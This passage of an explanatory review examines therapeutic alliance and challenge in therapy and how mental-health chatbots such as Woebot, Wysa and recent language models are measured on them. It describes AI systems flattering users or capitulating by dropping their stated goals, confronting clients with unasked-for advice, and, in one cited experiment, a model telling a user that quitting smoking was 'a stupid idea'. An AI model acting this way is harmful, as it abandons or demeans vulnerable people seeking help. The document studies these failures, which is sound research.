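The comparison with human therapy is also weak. Neither study included its own group of patients seeing a human therapist, and neither tested the differences statistically. In the Wysa study, the individual CBT average comes from 88 patients and the group CBT average from only 26, so given the spread of scores, the group average is uncertain by about 0.3 points either way. Beatty and colleagues also cite averages of 3.6 and 4.1 from other studies of therapy for depression, so a chatbot's bond score almost anywhere in that range could look comparable to a human therapist's. Both studies also compared only the bond scores, on which the chatbots did best, and not the task scores, which are most closely related to changing.

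Timing also makes the comparison harder. Patients in the human therapy studies had been in therapy for two to eight weeks, while Woebot's users had used the program for less than a week, five or ten minutes at a time. Woebot's researchers see this as a sign of how fast a bond can form, but an early rating could equally reflect novelty, hope or a pleasant tone. The human averages may also be too high, since patients who disliked their therapist could have left before the ratings were collected. In both chatbot studies, the chatbot itself asked the questions, so users told Woebot directly whether they thought it liked them.

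Four of the Woebot paper's five authors were employees with stock options, and the fifth had received fees from the company. Wysa staff helped write the Wysa study. These ties may have affected the papers' emphasis, though they don't make the figures wrong. The Woebot paper lists its authors' interests and the lack of a comparison group among its limitations, but its title refers to "human-level bonds" although users rated the tasks near the middle of the scale. The Wysa paper describes alliance as improving over time, although its test found no reliable change.

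The two studies do show that many people will describe a scripted program in the language of a relationship. Neither program generated its replies at the time, so the results may not apply to generative chatbots. Researchers have since measured alliance with newer products, including Therabot, Kai and Ash.

### What a high score means when the helper is a program

Agreeing on a goal takes more than going along with what the client wants. In their 2018 review, Flückiger and colleagues stress that a strong alliance often comes out of negotiation. In a session they use as an example, an anxious man calls his thought diary "damned silly stuff" but offers to do it because the therapist is the expert. The therapist talks with him about why he dislikes it, rather than dropping the diary or accepting his obedience, and it emerges that he is afraid of what an honest look at himself might lead to.

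Woebot could not have had that conversation, because its writers had chosen the exercises in advance. Its users seem to have noticed, as they gave 3.54 to the statement that they and Woebot were working towards agreed goals, but only 2.88 to the statement that they collaborated on setting them. Wysa's users showed a smaller gap, with 3.77 and 3.38. Most likely, people accepted the programs' aims without having had much say in them.

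A generative chatbot can discuss goals, suggest others and revise them. For measurement, it can count as having agreed to a goal if it returns to the goal when the user drifts away from it and objects when the user asks for something that would defeat it, even though philosophers may doubt that a program can agree to anything. For example, if a user said in March that he wanted to see his friends more, the chatbot should bring up that goal in April when he says he turned down a dinner with them. The WAI-SR cannot show whether the chatbot did this, so someone has to read the conversations.

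The bond statements, which clients use to rate whether the helper likes, respects, appreciates and cares about them, raise a different difficulty. A patient can be right or wrong about a therapist's regard, which may show in a remembered detail or a difficult remark made kindly. Two users who have had the same conversations with a chatbot may interpret the statements differently, so that one gives a 1 because software doesn't like anybody and the other gives a 5 because the tone was friendly.

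Even between humans, bond scores partly reflect the impression the therapist makes. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018), a meta-analysis of 53 studies, links alliance to how empathic and genuine the therapist appears. Language models are very good at sounding empathic. If a warm manner is a sign of something else that helps patients, such as close attention to their problems, a program that copies the manner could score well without helping them. But the manner itself may be what helps, in which case a program that copies it might help too. Current alliance scores can't distinguish these possibilities.

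A chatbot that always agreed with its user could score high on most of the form. Suppose Daniel fills it in about the chatbot that tells him he knows himself best. He gives 5 to all four bond statements and, since the chatbot has accepted his wish to be left in peace, 5 to all four goal statements. On the task statements, he gives 1 for being clearer about how he might change, 1 for new ways of looking at his problem, 3 for whether the work will help him make the changes he wants, and 5 for whether he and the chatbot are going about it correctly. His task average is only 2.5, but his overall average is 50 ÷ 12, or 4.17, which is well above the averages for Woebot and Wysa and would, on its own, suggest that the chatbot was serving him well.

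Real users may be harder to please. Some of Vecchione and colleagues' interviewees complained of a "yes-man", and they might have given it a lower score. But the example shows why researchers should publish the subscales as well as the total, and treat a high bond score with a low task score as a warning. Woebot's and Wysa's scores both show a milder form of that pattern. This doesn't prove that either program was too agreeable, because new users have had little time to learn anything, which could also explain a lower task score.

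*The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, 2025) describes two alliance questionnaires adapted for digital products. The Digital Working Alliance Inventory keeps Bordin's three parts but has only two statements for each. People answer from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), so a lower score means a stronger alliance, the reverse of the WAI-SR. The mobile version of the Agnew Relationship Measure is for apps that people use without a therapist. Its 25 statements cover bond, partnership, confidence, openness and client initiative, also on a seven-point scale. Openness and initiative are useful additions because they concern what the user contributes, but none of the five categories covers whether the app ever disagrees with the user. Xu doubts that such questionnaires capture a relationship that is new, changes from moment to moment, and involves a program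 with little memory.

Xu therefore asked 26 university students in New Zealand to describe their relationships with Woebot and Wysa in their own words. The students used each chatbot for two weeks, in random order. They saved screenshots of moments that affected them and discussed these in weekly interviews. Eighteen described at least a light bond with one or both chatbots, and one of them missed Woebot after stopping. The other eight felt no bond and used phrases such as "just a tool". Some students with low well-being felt a bond, as did some with higher well-being.

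What created a bond differed from student to student. Some wanted to lead the conversation and felt disregarded when Woebot kept them to its topic. Others had little to say and were glad that Woebot started. One wanted to lead on bad days and follow on ordinary ones. The students also cared about typing freely, warmth, casual language, privacy and whether the advice was useful. Of these themes, only the last is directly about getting better. The study was too small to show whether students who felt a bond improved more, but it suggests that an average alliance score hides differences between users, because the same chatbot behaviour can raise one person's rating and lower another's.

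### What would show that alliance carries change

If alliance is the reason a chatbot helps, it has to form before users improve. The simplest check is to measure symptoms at the start, alliance and symptoms after a week or two, and symptoms again a month or so later. If early alliance predicts later symptoms among people whose symptoms had changed by the same amount when alliance was measured, early improvement can't fully explain the link. The Woebot and Wysa studies recorded alliance early enough for this test, but they did not report whether users' symptoms later improved.

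Such a study would still compare different people. Someone who trusts easily may rate every helper highly and also recover faster, without either causing the other. To avoid this problem, researchers can measure the same person many times and compare each score with that person's own average. If Daniel usually rates his chatbot at 4.5, they can check whether he feels less dread than usual after a week in which he rated it at 4.8. His trusting nature stays the same from week to week, so it cannot explain the difference.

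Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, did this for the first seven sessions of human therapy, using 17 datasets with 5,350 patients from nine countries. Their main model was, in simplified form:

next session's symptoms = b × this session's alliance + c × this session's symptoms

Every score is measured from the patient's own average, in units of that patient's standard deviation. The estimate of b was −0.065, meaning that after a session in which a patient rated the alliance one standard deviation better than usual, symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower than they would otherwise have been. Symptoms also seemed to influence the alliance. When symptoms before a session were one standard deviation worse than usual, the patient rated the alliance 0.148 standard deviations lower afterwards.

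A cautious conclusion is that alliance and symptoms affect each other, and that the effect of alliance is small. It was weaker still among patients with more severe symptoms. Although the estimated effect of symptoms on alliance was twice as large as the reverse, the two aren't directly comparable, because the effect of symptoms had to last only through a session of about 50 minutes, while the effect of alliance had to last a week. Patients also rated both alliance and symptoms, so a good mood could improve both ratings. A within-person comparison controls only for what stays constant about a person. If Daniel's sister came to stay for two weeks, he might rate everything more kindly in the first week and feel less dread in the second, whatever the chatbot did. Chatbots could supply far more data than therapists do, because they can collect ratings after every conversation.

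Researchers with a randomised trial often use a mediation model instead. A mediator is a variable through which a treatment has its effect. Cuijpers and colleagues list the conditions that a mediator has to meet:

1. People who get the treatment improve more than the comparison group.
2. The treatment also changes the proposed mediator more than the comparison does.
3. Within the treated group, people whose mediator changes more also improve more.
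4. Once the analysis takes the mediator into account, the treatment's own effect shrinks or disappears.

All four conditions can hold even when the mediator has no effect on the outcome. In a hypothetical trial, one group gets a chatbot with a useful exercise and the other gets a chatbot without it. Half of the first group do the exercise. Their depression scores fall by 6 points and, pleased with the result, they rate the alliance at 4. Everyone else stays the same and rates it at 3. The group offered the exercise therefore improves by 3 points more on average, and its average alliance rating is 3.5 against 3. People who rate the alliance higher also improve more, and among people with the same alliance rating, the treatment has no remaining effect. A mediation model would attribute the whole benefit to alliance, although the exercise produced all of it.

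The model goes wrong because the researchers randomised who got which chatbot, but not who felt a strong alliance. Whatever led some users to feel a stronger alliance may also have made them better. Measuring alliance before the scores fall would expose this particular mistake, but it would not help if something unmeasured, such as motivation, came first and caused both the alliance and the improvement. The second condition also makes little sense when the comparison group is a waiting list, because people on a waiting list have no helper to form an alliance with.

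The remaining step is an experiment that changes the alliance itself. The 2018 review by Flückiger and colleagues rules this out for human therapy because nobody can ethically or sensibly assign patients to a bad relationship. It is easier with software, because a company could test improvements without giving anyone a worse chatbot than the existing one. It could give everyone the same exercises and randomly vary only whether the chatbot remembers past conversations, negotiates goals or explains why it suggests a task. If the version with the better alliance also produced more recovery, and users had done the same exercises for the same length of time, there would be much stronger evidence that alliance contributes to recovery.

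The alliance can be hard to change. In *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers*, Wang, Carrington and colleagues (2025) had 28 family caregivers talk to four versions of a generative chatbot in random order, for five minutes each. Some versions had instructions from motivational interviewing, and two also had a method for tracing what leads up to a problem. After each conversation, the caregivers rated the alliance on four questions from 0 to 10. The best version averaged 32.5 out of 40, but the differences between the four could easily have been due to chance. One caregiver complained that a version sometimes "just agreed without offering much insight". With so few people and such short chats, the study could have missed a real difference. But Elahimanesh and colleagues also found no reliable difference in trust or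 perceived empathy between their three versions. Researchers therefore need to confirm that they have changed the alliance before they look for an effect on symptoms.

The trial would also have to be large. Even if the whole correlation of 0.278 were causal, a redesign that raised alliance by half a standard deviation would improve outcomes by half of 0.278, or about 0.14 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need roughly 800 people in each group. That is far more than most therapy researchers can recruit, but Woebot collected 36,070 questionnaires from six months of sign-ups.

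## Challenge and confrontation in human therapy

A therapist whom Daniel trusts still has to decide how to answer when he says he prefers solitude. She could question the remark, draw out his own doubts about it, or accept it and wait. Each choice is supported by a school of therapy, and the schools disagree about whether people change because someone challenges them. Much of the research on their claims concerns people who drink or use drugs, so it applies to Daniel only by analogy.

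### Three theories of change

Cognitive therapists think people often stay unwell because they never test their beliefs. According to an article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, changing an underlying belief can relieve suffering and improve how a person feels, thinks and behaves. Daniel's avoidance keeps him from finding out whether people think he is dull, so somebody has to help him test that belief.

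Cognitive therapists usually challenge a patient's beliefs by asking questions rather than saying the patient is wrong, a method called Socratic dialogue or guided discovery. In *Action, Dialogue & Discovery*, Padesky (2019) revisits her 1993 address on whether the method is for changing minds or guiding discovery, and favours discovery. In her version, the therapist asks for concrete details, listens, summarises, and only then asks how the details fit the belief. In *Socratic Dialogue in Action-Packed CBT*, Mollick (2021) describes patients closing their eyes and reliving a real situation before they answer, which fits Padesky's view that action in the session changes people more than talk does.

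Exposure takes this further. The patient enters the situation they fear, stays in it, and finds out what happens, usually many times. Daniel, for example, might spend an hour at the dinner. Exposure is among the best-supported treatments for anxiety, whereas the evidence on questioning is limited. *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023), a research review, found signs that such questions reduce depression from one session to the next, especially in pessimistic patients, but no research on whether they leave patients better at the end of therapy.

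Motivational interviewing grew out of an unexpected result in a trial of behaviour therapy for problem drinking. The American psychologist William Miller had trained nine counsellors for the trial, and three supervisors ranked them by how much empathy they showed. Miller and Rose report in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* that this ranking accounted for two thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later (a correlation of 0.82) and a quarter of it after two years. The counsellor's empathy mattered far more than which behavioural treatment the client received. With only nine counsellors, one or two unusually good or bad ones could have produced much of the effect, but the finding led Miller to look at how counsellors talk.

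His theory starts from ambivalence. A drinker usually has reasons to stop and reasons to carry on, and if the counsellor argues for stopping, the drinker ends up defending the drinking. People also tend to believe what they hear themselves say. The counsellor therefore tries to get the client to voice reasons for change, which practitioners call change talk. When the client argues for staying the same, which they call sustain talk, the counsellor responds with empathy. If Daniel himself gives a reason to change, such as missing his friends, he has no argument from the counsellor to resist.

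The American psychologist Carl Rogers, whose work Miller built on, went further and held that acceptance itself frees people to change. In the 1950s he set out conditions he considered necessary and sufficient for change, including accurate empathy, positive regard and congruence, meaning that the therapist is genuine. People who expect criticism concentrate on defending themselves. Daniel's sister may have told him to get out more so often that he has an answer ready. With a therapist who wants nothing from him, he doesn't need that answer and may admit that he lay awake after turning down the last invitation. Congruence rules out flattery, because a therapist who privately doubts Daniel's account and praises it anyway is not being genuine.

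### What happened when counsellors argued with drinkers

*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993) compared the two styles directly. The study randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a two-session check-up in a confrontational style, the same check-up in a client-centred style, or a waiting list. In the confrontational style, counsellors tried to persuade clients that they needed to change and challenged any resistance. In the client-centred style, they reflected back what clients said and drew out clients' own concerns. The same counsellors delivered both styles, so a difference in results could not come from one team being kinder or more skilled.

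Clients in the client-centred group voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance as those in the confrontational group, but the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. Across the trial, drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and stayed down a year later. The strongest evidence against confrontation was that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking after a year (a correlation of r = 0.65).

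The researchers randomised the counselling style but not how often a counsellor confronted each client, so that figure doesn't prove that confrontation makes drinkers worse. Counsellors presumably argue most with clients who insist that nothing is wrong, and those clients might have drunk more whatever anyone said to them. The randomised comparison avoids this problem and showed no difference in drinking. But with only about 14 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was more than one standard deviation, which is larger than most treatments achieve.

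The effect on resistance is better established. Miller and Rose cite a 1985 study by Patterson and Forgatch in which clients' resistance rose and fell as therapists switched between directive and reflective styles within a session. Because resistance changed within the same clients, differences in their personalities cannot explain the effect.

Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants in which coders had counted what counsellors and clients said. The main correlations were:

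| Link | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Recommended techniques and change talk | 0.55 |
| Recommended techniques and sustain talk | 0.40 |
| Confronting, warning or unasked-for advice, and sustain talk | 0.16 |
| Sustain talk and worse behaviour later | 0.19 |
| Change talk and worse behaviour later | −0.01 |
| Counsellor's empathy and worse behaviour later | −0.04 (not reliable) |

Two of these figures don't fit the theory well. Good technique was associated with more client talk both for and against change, partly because longer sessions contain more of everything. And people who gave more reasons to change were no more likely to change, although people who gave more reasons to stay the same did somewhat worse. The results fit the theory better when researchers use proportions. Counsellors who used a larger share of recommended techniques had clients with a larger share of change talk (a correlation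 of 0.11), and those clients later reduced their risky behaviour more (0.16). If both links were causal, the effect of technique on behaviour by this route would be 0.11 × 0.16, or about 0.02. Coding errors make such correlations look smaller than they are, but it is still hard to believe that this is the main way people change.

The kind of talk may matter more than the amount. Miller and Rose describe how the linguist Paul Amrhein rated the strength of clients' statements about giving up drugs. Statements about wanting to stop, or having reasons to, did not directly predict abstinence, but commitment that grew stronger over the session did. Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, likewise found that some types of statement predict outcomes better than others. "I miss my friends" might therefore be a weaker sign of change than "I'll go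 on Friday".

Most counsellors in these studies were already good at empathy, scoring 4.3 out of 5 on average, so the empathy result is weaker evidence against Rogers than it looks. If nearly everyone is empathic, differences in empathy cannot explain much. Magill and colleagues recommend testing Rogers's idea in ordinary practice, where counsellors' empathy varies more.

Motivational interviewing helps many people. In three trials that Miller and Rose describe, clients who had one such session before a treatment programme were twice as likely to be abstinent three to six months later as those who went straight into the programme. In a larger trial with 1,726 clients, four sessions of a treatment based on motivational interviewing worked about as well as twelve sessions of either of two other treatments. Other trials found no benefit. So people can change without anyone confronting them,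 though nobody has shown that they change because they voiced the reasons for it themselves.

### Ruptures and repair

Therapists who do challenge patients risk damaging the alliance. A rupture is a breakdown in collaboration or a strain in the bond. In a withdrawal rupture, the patient or therapist moves away from the other, for example by going quiet. In a confrontation rupture, one of them moves against the other. (Here "confrontation" can describe an angry patient, whereas in the drinking studies it describes the counsellor.)

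*Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026) combined four studies with 301 clients and found that ruptures were associated with poorer outcomes (r = −0.21). This doesn't prove that ruptures do harm, because clients who are hard to help may also have more ruptures. Timing may also matter. In one of the four studies, of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder, ruptures in sessions 3 and 9 were associated with less improvement in their relationships, while ruptures in session 15 were associated with more. Their symptoms didn't follow this pattern, and with so few people the reversal could be due to chance.

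Two earlier meta-analyses cited by Babl and colleagues linked repairing ruptures to better outcomes, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.29. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* explains that therapists typically repair a rupture by inviting the patient to talk about what went wrong, taking the complaint seriously and accepting part of the blame. The correlations may overstate the effect of repair, since patients who are getting better are probably easier to make up with. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) points out that the link may not be causal and that training therapists in repair had not reliably improved outcomes, perhaps because there were too few studies. Holmström, Kykyri and Martela (2023), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities of the Therapist's Metacommunication*, criticise the assumption that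 a rupture has healed if the client keeps coming. A patient may return out of habit or for lack of anywhere else to go, as some people do with chatbots.

The most direct evidence on challenge comes from a University of Bern study, *Impact of confrontations by therapists on impairment and utilization* (Möseneder, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), which rated video recordings of 77 therapies. The researchers defined confrontation as drawing attention to discrepancies, which is milder than the confrontation in the drinking studies, so their results do not contradict those studies. Challenges tended to occur alongside ruptures in the alliance and attempts to repair them. But patients whose therapists used challenge during a repair attempt had better outcomes than patients whose therapists attempted no repair or repaired without challenge. The researchers suggest that challenge may temporarily strain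 the alliance but still help if the therapist uses it to address the strain openly.

This study was observational, and skilled therapists may both be more willing to challenge patients at tense moments and get better results for other reasons. In a study by Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018), however, raters thought that pointing out a patient's patterns was generally less effective during a rupture and better left to later sessions. Both findings could be right if the useful challenge during a rupture is about the rupture itself ("You said that was fine, but you look annoyed with me") and questions about the patient's life wait until therapist and patient are on good terms again.

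*Confronting Patients* (Moeseneder, Figlioli and Caspar, 2017) reports interviews with 15 therapists at the Bern clinic about how they challenge patients. The therapists said they secured the relationship first, and some warned patients in the early sessions that therapy would hurt. They softened a challenge with a friendly voice or by offering it as an idea the patient could reject, then watched the response. They did not need the patient to agree, and they regarded hasty agreement as a bad sign, along with self-justification and changing the subject. Silence could mean either reflection or withdrawal. These are the opinions of volunteers from one clinic, but they explain why two therapists can say the same words with different results.

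### One remark, four replies

Suppose that Daniel has been seeing a counsellor for two months because he wanted to see more of his friends. One calm afternoon he mentions that he has turned down a friend's dinner, and adds that he simply prefers solitude. The counsellor could reply in any of these ways:

| Reply | Words |
|---|---|
| Validation alone | "It was a relief to have the evening to yourself." |
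| Capitulation | "Then let's forget about seeing more of your friends. You know yourself best." |
| Confrontation | "You don't prefer solitude, you're scared. Ring him now and say you're coming." |
| Well-timed challenge | "It was a relief to stay in. You also told me that his birthday was the best night of your year. How do those two fit together?" |

If a therapist only validates Daniel's feelings, a follower of Rogers would expect him to feel less need to defend himself and perhaps to add that the evening was rather long. A motivational interviewer would consider validation a good start but would soon ask what he had missed by staying in, because he might otherwise keep listing what he likes about being alone. A cognitive therapist would expect Daniel to enjoy the session but keep his belief.

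A counsellor who capitulates sounds similar, but she gives up the goal Daniel came with. The motivational interviewer and the cognitive therapist would both expect him to go home relieved and find it easier to refuse the next invitation. Rogers's followers would be less troubled by the change of goal, since they leave goals to the client, but they would object if the counsellor didn't believe what she was saying.

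Chen and colleagues score counsellors' replies from 0 to 3 on whether they keep the client's goal in view, and again on whether they respect the client's position. A good reply needs at least 2 on both. A reply that only validates Daniel's feelings would score too low on the first scale because it doesn't connect to his goal of seeing friends, so their scheme would count it as capitulation. A Rogerian would say this overlooks the counsellor's reason for waiting. Whether validation alone is a mistake depends on what Daniel says next, which a score for a single reply cannot include.

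All three schools would advise against the confrontation. Motivational interviewers and Rogerians would expect Daniel to insist that he likes being alone, and to believe it a little more each time he said so. The cognitive therapist agrees that he should go to the dinner but would want him to choose it as a test of his fear, because if he goes under orders he can tell himself that it doesn't count. *Safeguarding the Therapeutic Alliance* describes irritation and anger as the usual reaction when a therapist dismisses a client's view and claims to know the client's life better than the client does. Given the evidence from the drinkers, it is fair to predict an argument, but not that Daniel would be worse off a year later.

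A cognitive therapist would choose the challenge, hoping that Daniel remembers what made the birthday good and agrees to try an hour at the next gathering. A motivational interviewer could use the same question, since it leaves Daniel to explain the discrepancy, and would listen for whether he argues for going or for staying at home. A Rogerian would worry that the counsellor already knows the answer she wants, and would accept the question only if the counsellor was really curious.

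Even this approach may fail. In an example from the Bern interviews, a therapist suggests to a patient with social phobia that he both longs for company and fears rejection, and the patient answers that being with others isn't that important to him. The therapist apologises for having misunderstood and asks how the patient would describe the two sides himself, which repairs the damage without dropping the subject. If Daniel really does prefer solitude, the same question would let him explain that one birthday a year is plenty, whereas the confrontation would have left him no way to be right.

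The challenge is well timed because Daniel trusts the counsellor, told her about the birthday himself, and is calm. If he had just come from a humiliating lunch with colleagues, the same sentence could have sounded like an accusation.

### Chatbots built to disagree

Users' complaints about "yes-man" chatbots have led some researchers to propose the opposite. Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, argue that developers too readily equate good AI with agreeable AI, and that disagreeable, critical or even rude systems could help people examine their assumptions and become more resilient. They distinguish three types of antagonism: adversarial, where the system plays against the user; argumentative, where it opposes the user's ideas, for example by questioning Daniel's preference for solitude; and personal, where it attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character, for example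 by calling Daniel a coward.

Cai and colleagues tried antagonistic systems on themselves. When one researcher described a personal difficulty, a model replied flippantly that they had better things to do, and the researcher put down the phone and did something else. The standard version of GPT-4 offered sympathy and a list of suggestions, which kept the researcher talking without easing the distress. Another model told a researcher that quitting smoking was "a stupid idea" and that they probably weren't serious about it. The team also held a two-hour workshop where 17 people designed imaginary products, such as an assistant that interrupts users who are about to overspend on takeaways. None of this tested whether antagonism benefits anyone, and Cai and colleagues present their paper as a provocation.

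The researchers add three safeguards. Users must opt in, the system should take account of when and where it is antagonistic, and a role-play or stated purpose should frame the exchange. Winecoff (2025), in *Artificial Sweeteners*, supports a milder version that she calls "productive friction", which clinicians and patients would help design. These conditions resemble how the Bern therapists warn patients early on and present a challenge as something the patient can reject.

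Consent is the easiest for a chatbot to copy. Timing is harder, and Cai and colleagues concede that sensors and chat logs cannot accurately measure whether someone is ready. They also warn that people can come to harm even when they have agreed to take part and can stop at any time. In Psychiatric Times' *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026), the head of a therapy practice argues that discomfort is often a critical part of healing, but that chatbots miss body language and do not understand a client's family, culture or history. A chatbot can easily ask the question about the birthday, so she goes too far in saying that only humans can challenge destructive thoughts. Her point about context is stronger, because without a record of earlier conversations a chatbot would not know about the birthday, and it might challenge a man who is grieving or has good reason to avoid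 a particular friend.

A chatbot also has fewer chances to repair the damage. A patient who goes quiet is still in the room, and usually has another appointment. Daniel can close the app, and if he uses it because he has nobody else to talk to, a clumsy challenge could drive him away from the only support he has. But a question that would shame him in front of a person might be tolerable from a program. Nobody can tell from studies of human therapists which effect is larger.

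Counting challenges would therefore give the same score to a chatbot that tells Daniel he is scared and one that asks about the birthday. Coders also need to record what information the chatbot already had about him, how he answered, and how it responded if he took offence. The Bern therapists would not count it as a success if he typed "you're right, I'll go" within two seconds.

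## What coded transcripts show about chatbots' conduct

To count how often a chatbot challenges users, researchers code its conversations, which means reading the replies and deciding which ones are challenges. Several teams published coded chatbot conversations in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, language models pushed clients towards change far more often than they gave in to them. In another, the most common failure was agreeing for too long with people who felt hopeless. Part of the conflict arises because the coders meant different things by their labels, and even trained psychologists apply some of those labels inconsistently.

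### Labelling one turn at a time

A coder reads one of the helper's turns and what came before it, then records what the turn does. Baldo and colleagues' manual has ten labels, called moves, and an eleventh for greetings and logistics. The labels follow a turn's purpose rather than its grammar. If a counsellor asks Daniel how late he stayed at the birthday party, the coder labels the question an inquiry. If she asks how the best night of his year fits with preferring solitude, the coder labels this question a challenge, because its purpose is to test a belief. If she suggests that staying in protects him from finding out whether people think he is dull, the coder labels it an interpretation, because she is offering an explanation he hasn't given. One turn can have several labels. If she begins that same turn by saying that it was a relief to stay in, the coder adds "shared understanding",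 the label for reflecting or validating what a client has said.

Two coders can agree on nearly every turn and still disagree about challenges, because challenges are rare. Suppose each of them marks 5 turns out of 100 as challenges, but they have only 2 of those turns in common. They agree on 94 turns, mostly because neither saw a challenge there. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

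These coders disagree on 6% of the turns. If they had distributed the same labels at random, they would have disagreed on about 9.5%, so alpha is 1 − (6 ÷ 9.5), or 0.37. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually hope for 0.8 and treat about 0.67 as the lowest value that supports tentative conclusions. Cohen's kappa, another common measure, works similarly.

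Baldo and colleagues recruited five licensed psychologists, each with more than six years of practice, and trained them on two transcripts. All five then coded the same 2,620 turns. Their agreement, measured by alpha, averaged 0.627 on real therapy sessions and 0.522 on sessions that a language model had led without help. They agreed fairly well on what counted as an inquiry (0.710), but poorly on what counted as a challenge (0.335) and least on "supporting change" (0.185), which includes drawing out a person's own reasons for changing. Any count of challenges or "supporting change" is therefore rough, although these moves are among the most relevant to whether a chatbot encourages change.

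### Many questions and few exercises

Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Sword Health, used the manual to compare human therapists with three recent models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.6 Terra and GLM 5.2. In one test, each model read part of a real session of CBT or a related therapy and wrote the therapist's next turn. In the other, it led a whole session with a patient played by another language model. A separate model did the coding, and it agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another.

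The table gives the share of turns containing each of eight moves, averaged over the three models, and the psychologists' agreement on each move.

| Move | Human therapists | Models continuing a human session | Models leading a session | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% | 0.710 |
| Shared understanding | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% | 0.652 |
| Skill-building | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.3% | 0.592 |
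| Explaining how problems or treatments work | 5.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 0.584 |
| Planning a next step | 4.3% | 4.9% | 6.7% | 0.590 |
| Challenge | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.4% | 0.335 |
| Interpretation | 3.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 0.454 |
| Supporting change | 1.8% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 0.185 |

Baldo and colleagues conclude that models ask too many questions compared with therapists. That is probably right, but the set-up exaggerates the gap. Their instructions limited each model to two sentences and one act per turn, and said that a single question with no preamble was fine. A therapist who reflects what a client said and then asks a question gets both labels, but the model had to choose one. The human sessions were also spoken, and the coding rules count a lone "okay" as shared understanding, a kind of remark that therapists often make but a chatbot has little reason to type.

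The models almost never started skill-building, which means teaching or rehearsing something during the session, such as a breathing exercise or a difficult conversation. This finding is harder to dismiss, because the models did continue exercises that a human therapist had already started, so their instructions did not prevent skill-building. In one real session, a client had been putting off a decision about pay rates, and the therapist asked the client to imagine having just announced them. Of the 18 replies that the models wrote at the same point, 16 only asked for more information, such as what the client feared people would think. A chatbot like this might talk with Daniel for an hour about Friday's dinner without helping him rehearse what he could say when he arrives.

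The researchers then gave the model the moves as tools and required it to pick at least one before each reply. In the human sessions, the share of turns with questions fell from 64% to 44%, and shared understanding doubled. But skill-building in model-led sessions rose only to 1.9%. Describing the moves in the instructions without requiring the model to pick one changed little.

The models challenged clients at least as often as the therapists did, despite chatbots' reputation for agreeing with users. The comparison is weak, with an alpha of 0.335, and it covers only how often the models challenged people, not whether they challenged the beliefs that needed it. Even cognitive therapists challenge clients in only 4% of turns, or about twice in a session of average length for this sample (46 turns), so the placement of those challenges matters a good deal.

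Chatbots should not necessarily copy the therapists' pattern. Some of the recordings were demonstrations for training, and Baldo and colleagues had no information on whether any of the patients recovered. They present their figures as a description of how models differ from therapists, not as a standard.

### When a client argues against change

Chen and colleagues studied moments when a client in motivational interviewing argues for staying the same. They took 452 such moments from a public collection of 133 counselling transcripts and had language models write the counsellor's next reply. Another model scored the replies on two scales.

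| Score | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drops the goal, for example by agreeing that change is unnecessary | Argues, warns, moralises or gives advice without permission |
| 1 | Drifts, with no link to the goal | Offers generic sympathy that misses what the client said |
| 2 | Keeps the subject of change alive | Accurately reflects the client's position |
| 3 | Keeps it alive and opens a next step | Reflects the feeling underneath, or says the choice is the client's |

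A reply that scores at least 2 on both persistence and attunement counts as "rolling with resistance", which is what a motivational interviewer aims for. A reply that reaches 2 only on persistence counts as confrontation, and one that reaches 2 only on attunement counts as capitulation. A reply that scores below 2 on both counts as a collapse.

All three models confronted clients much more often than they capitulated. Llama-3.1-8B confronted clients in 24% of its replies and capitulated in 7%. The figures were 35% and 8.5% for Qwen3-8B, and 60% and 3% for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers had set the models to choose words with considerable randomness, which brings out more failures. When Qwen3-8B always chose the most likely next word, 85% of its replies to the test messages rolled with resistance, compared with 52% when its word choice was random.

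"Confrontation" is also a harsh name for much of what these models did. It covers unasked-for advice and any reply that scores below 2 for attunement, including replies that stay on the subject but respond to the client with stock sympathy. In one example, a client says that something is normal for university students. The model says that it hears them, then asks whether they have thought about the effects on their health, relationships or schoolwork. That reply scored 1 for attunement, so it counts as confrontation, though many people would find it only a little preachy and few would call it an argument.

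### What happened when researchers trained the pushing out

Chen and colleagues then tested whether training could cure one failure without causing the other. They used direct preference optimisation, a common way to shape a model's manner. The model receives pairs of replies to the same message, one better and one worse, and the training increases this quantity:

β × [log(new ÷ old probability of the better reply) − log(new ÷ old probability of the worse reply)]

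"Old" refers to the model before training, and a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. The researchers varied only which failure supplied the worse replies. Afterwards, another model compared the trained and untrained models' replies to 142 new messages without knowing which was which. It picked the reply that better kept the goal alive and, separately, the one that better respected the client's autonomy. The win-rate is the share of comparisons that the changed model won, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means no difference. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

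| Version of the model | Goal persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against capitulation | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Trained against both failures | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Trained against confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Not trained, but instructed to roll with resistance | 0.45 | 0.81 |

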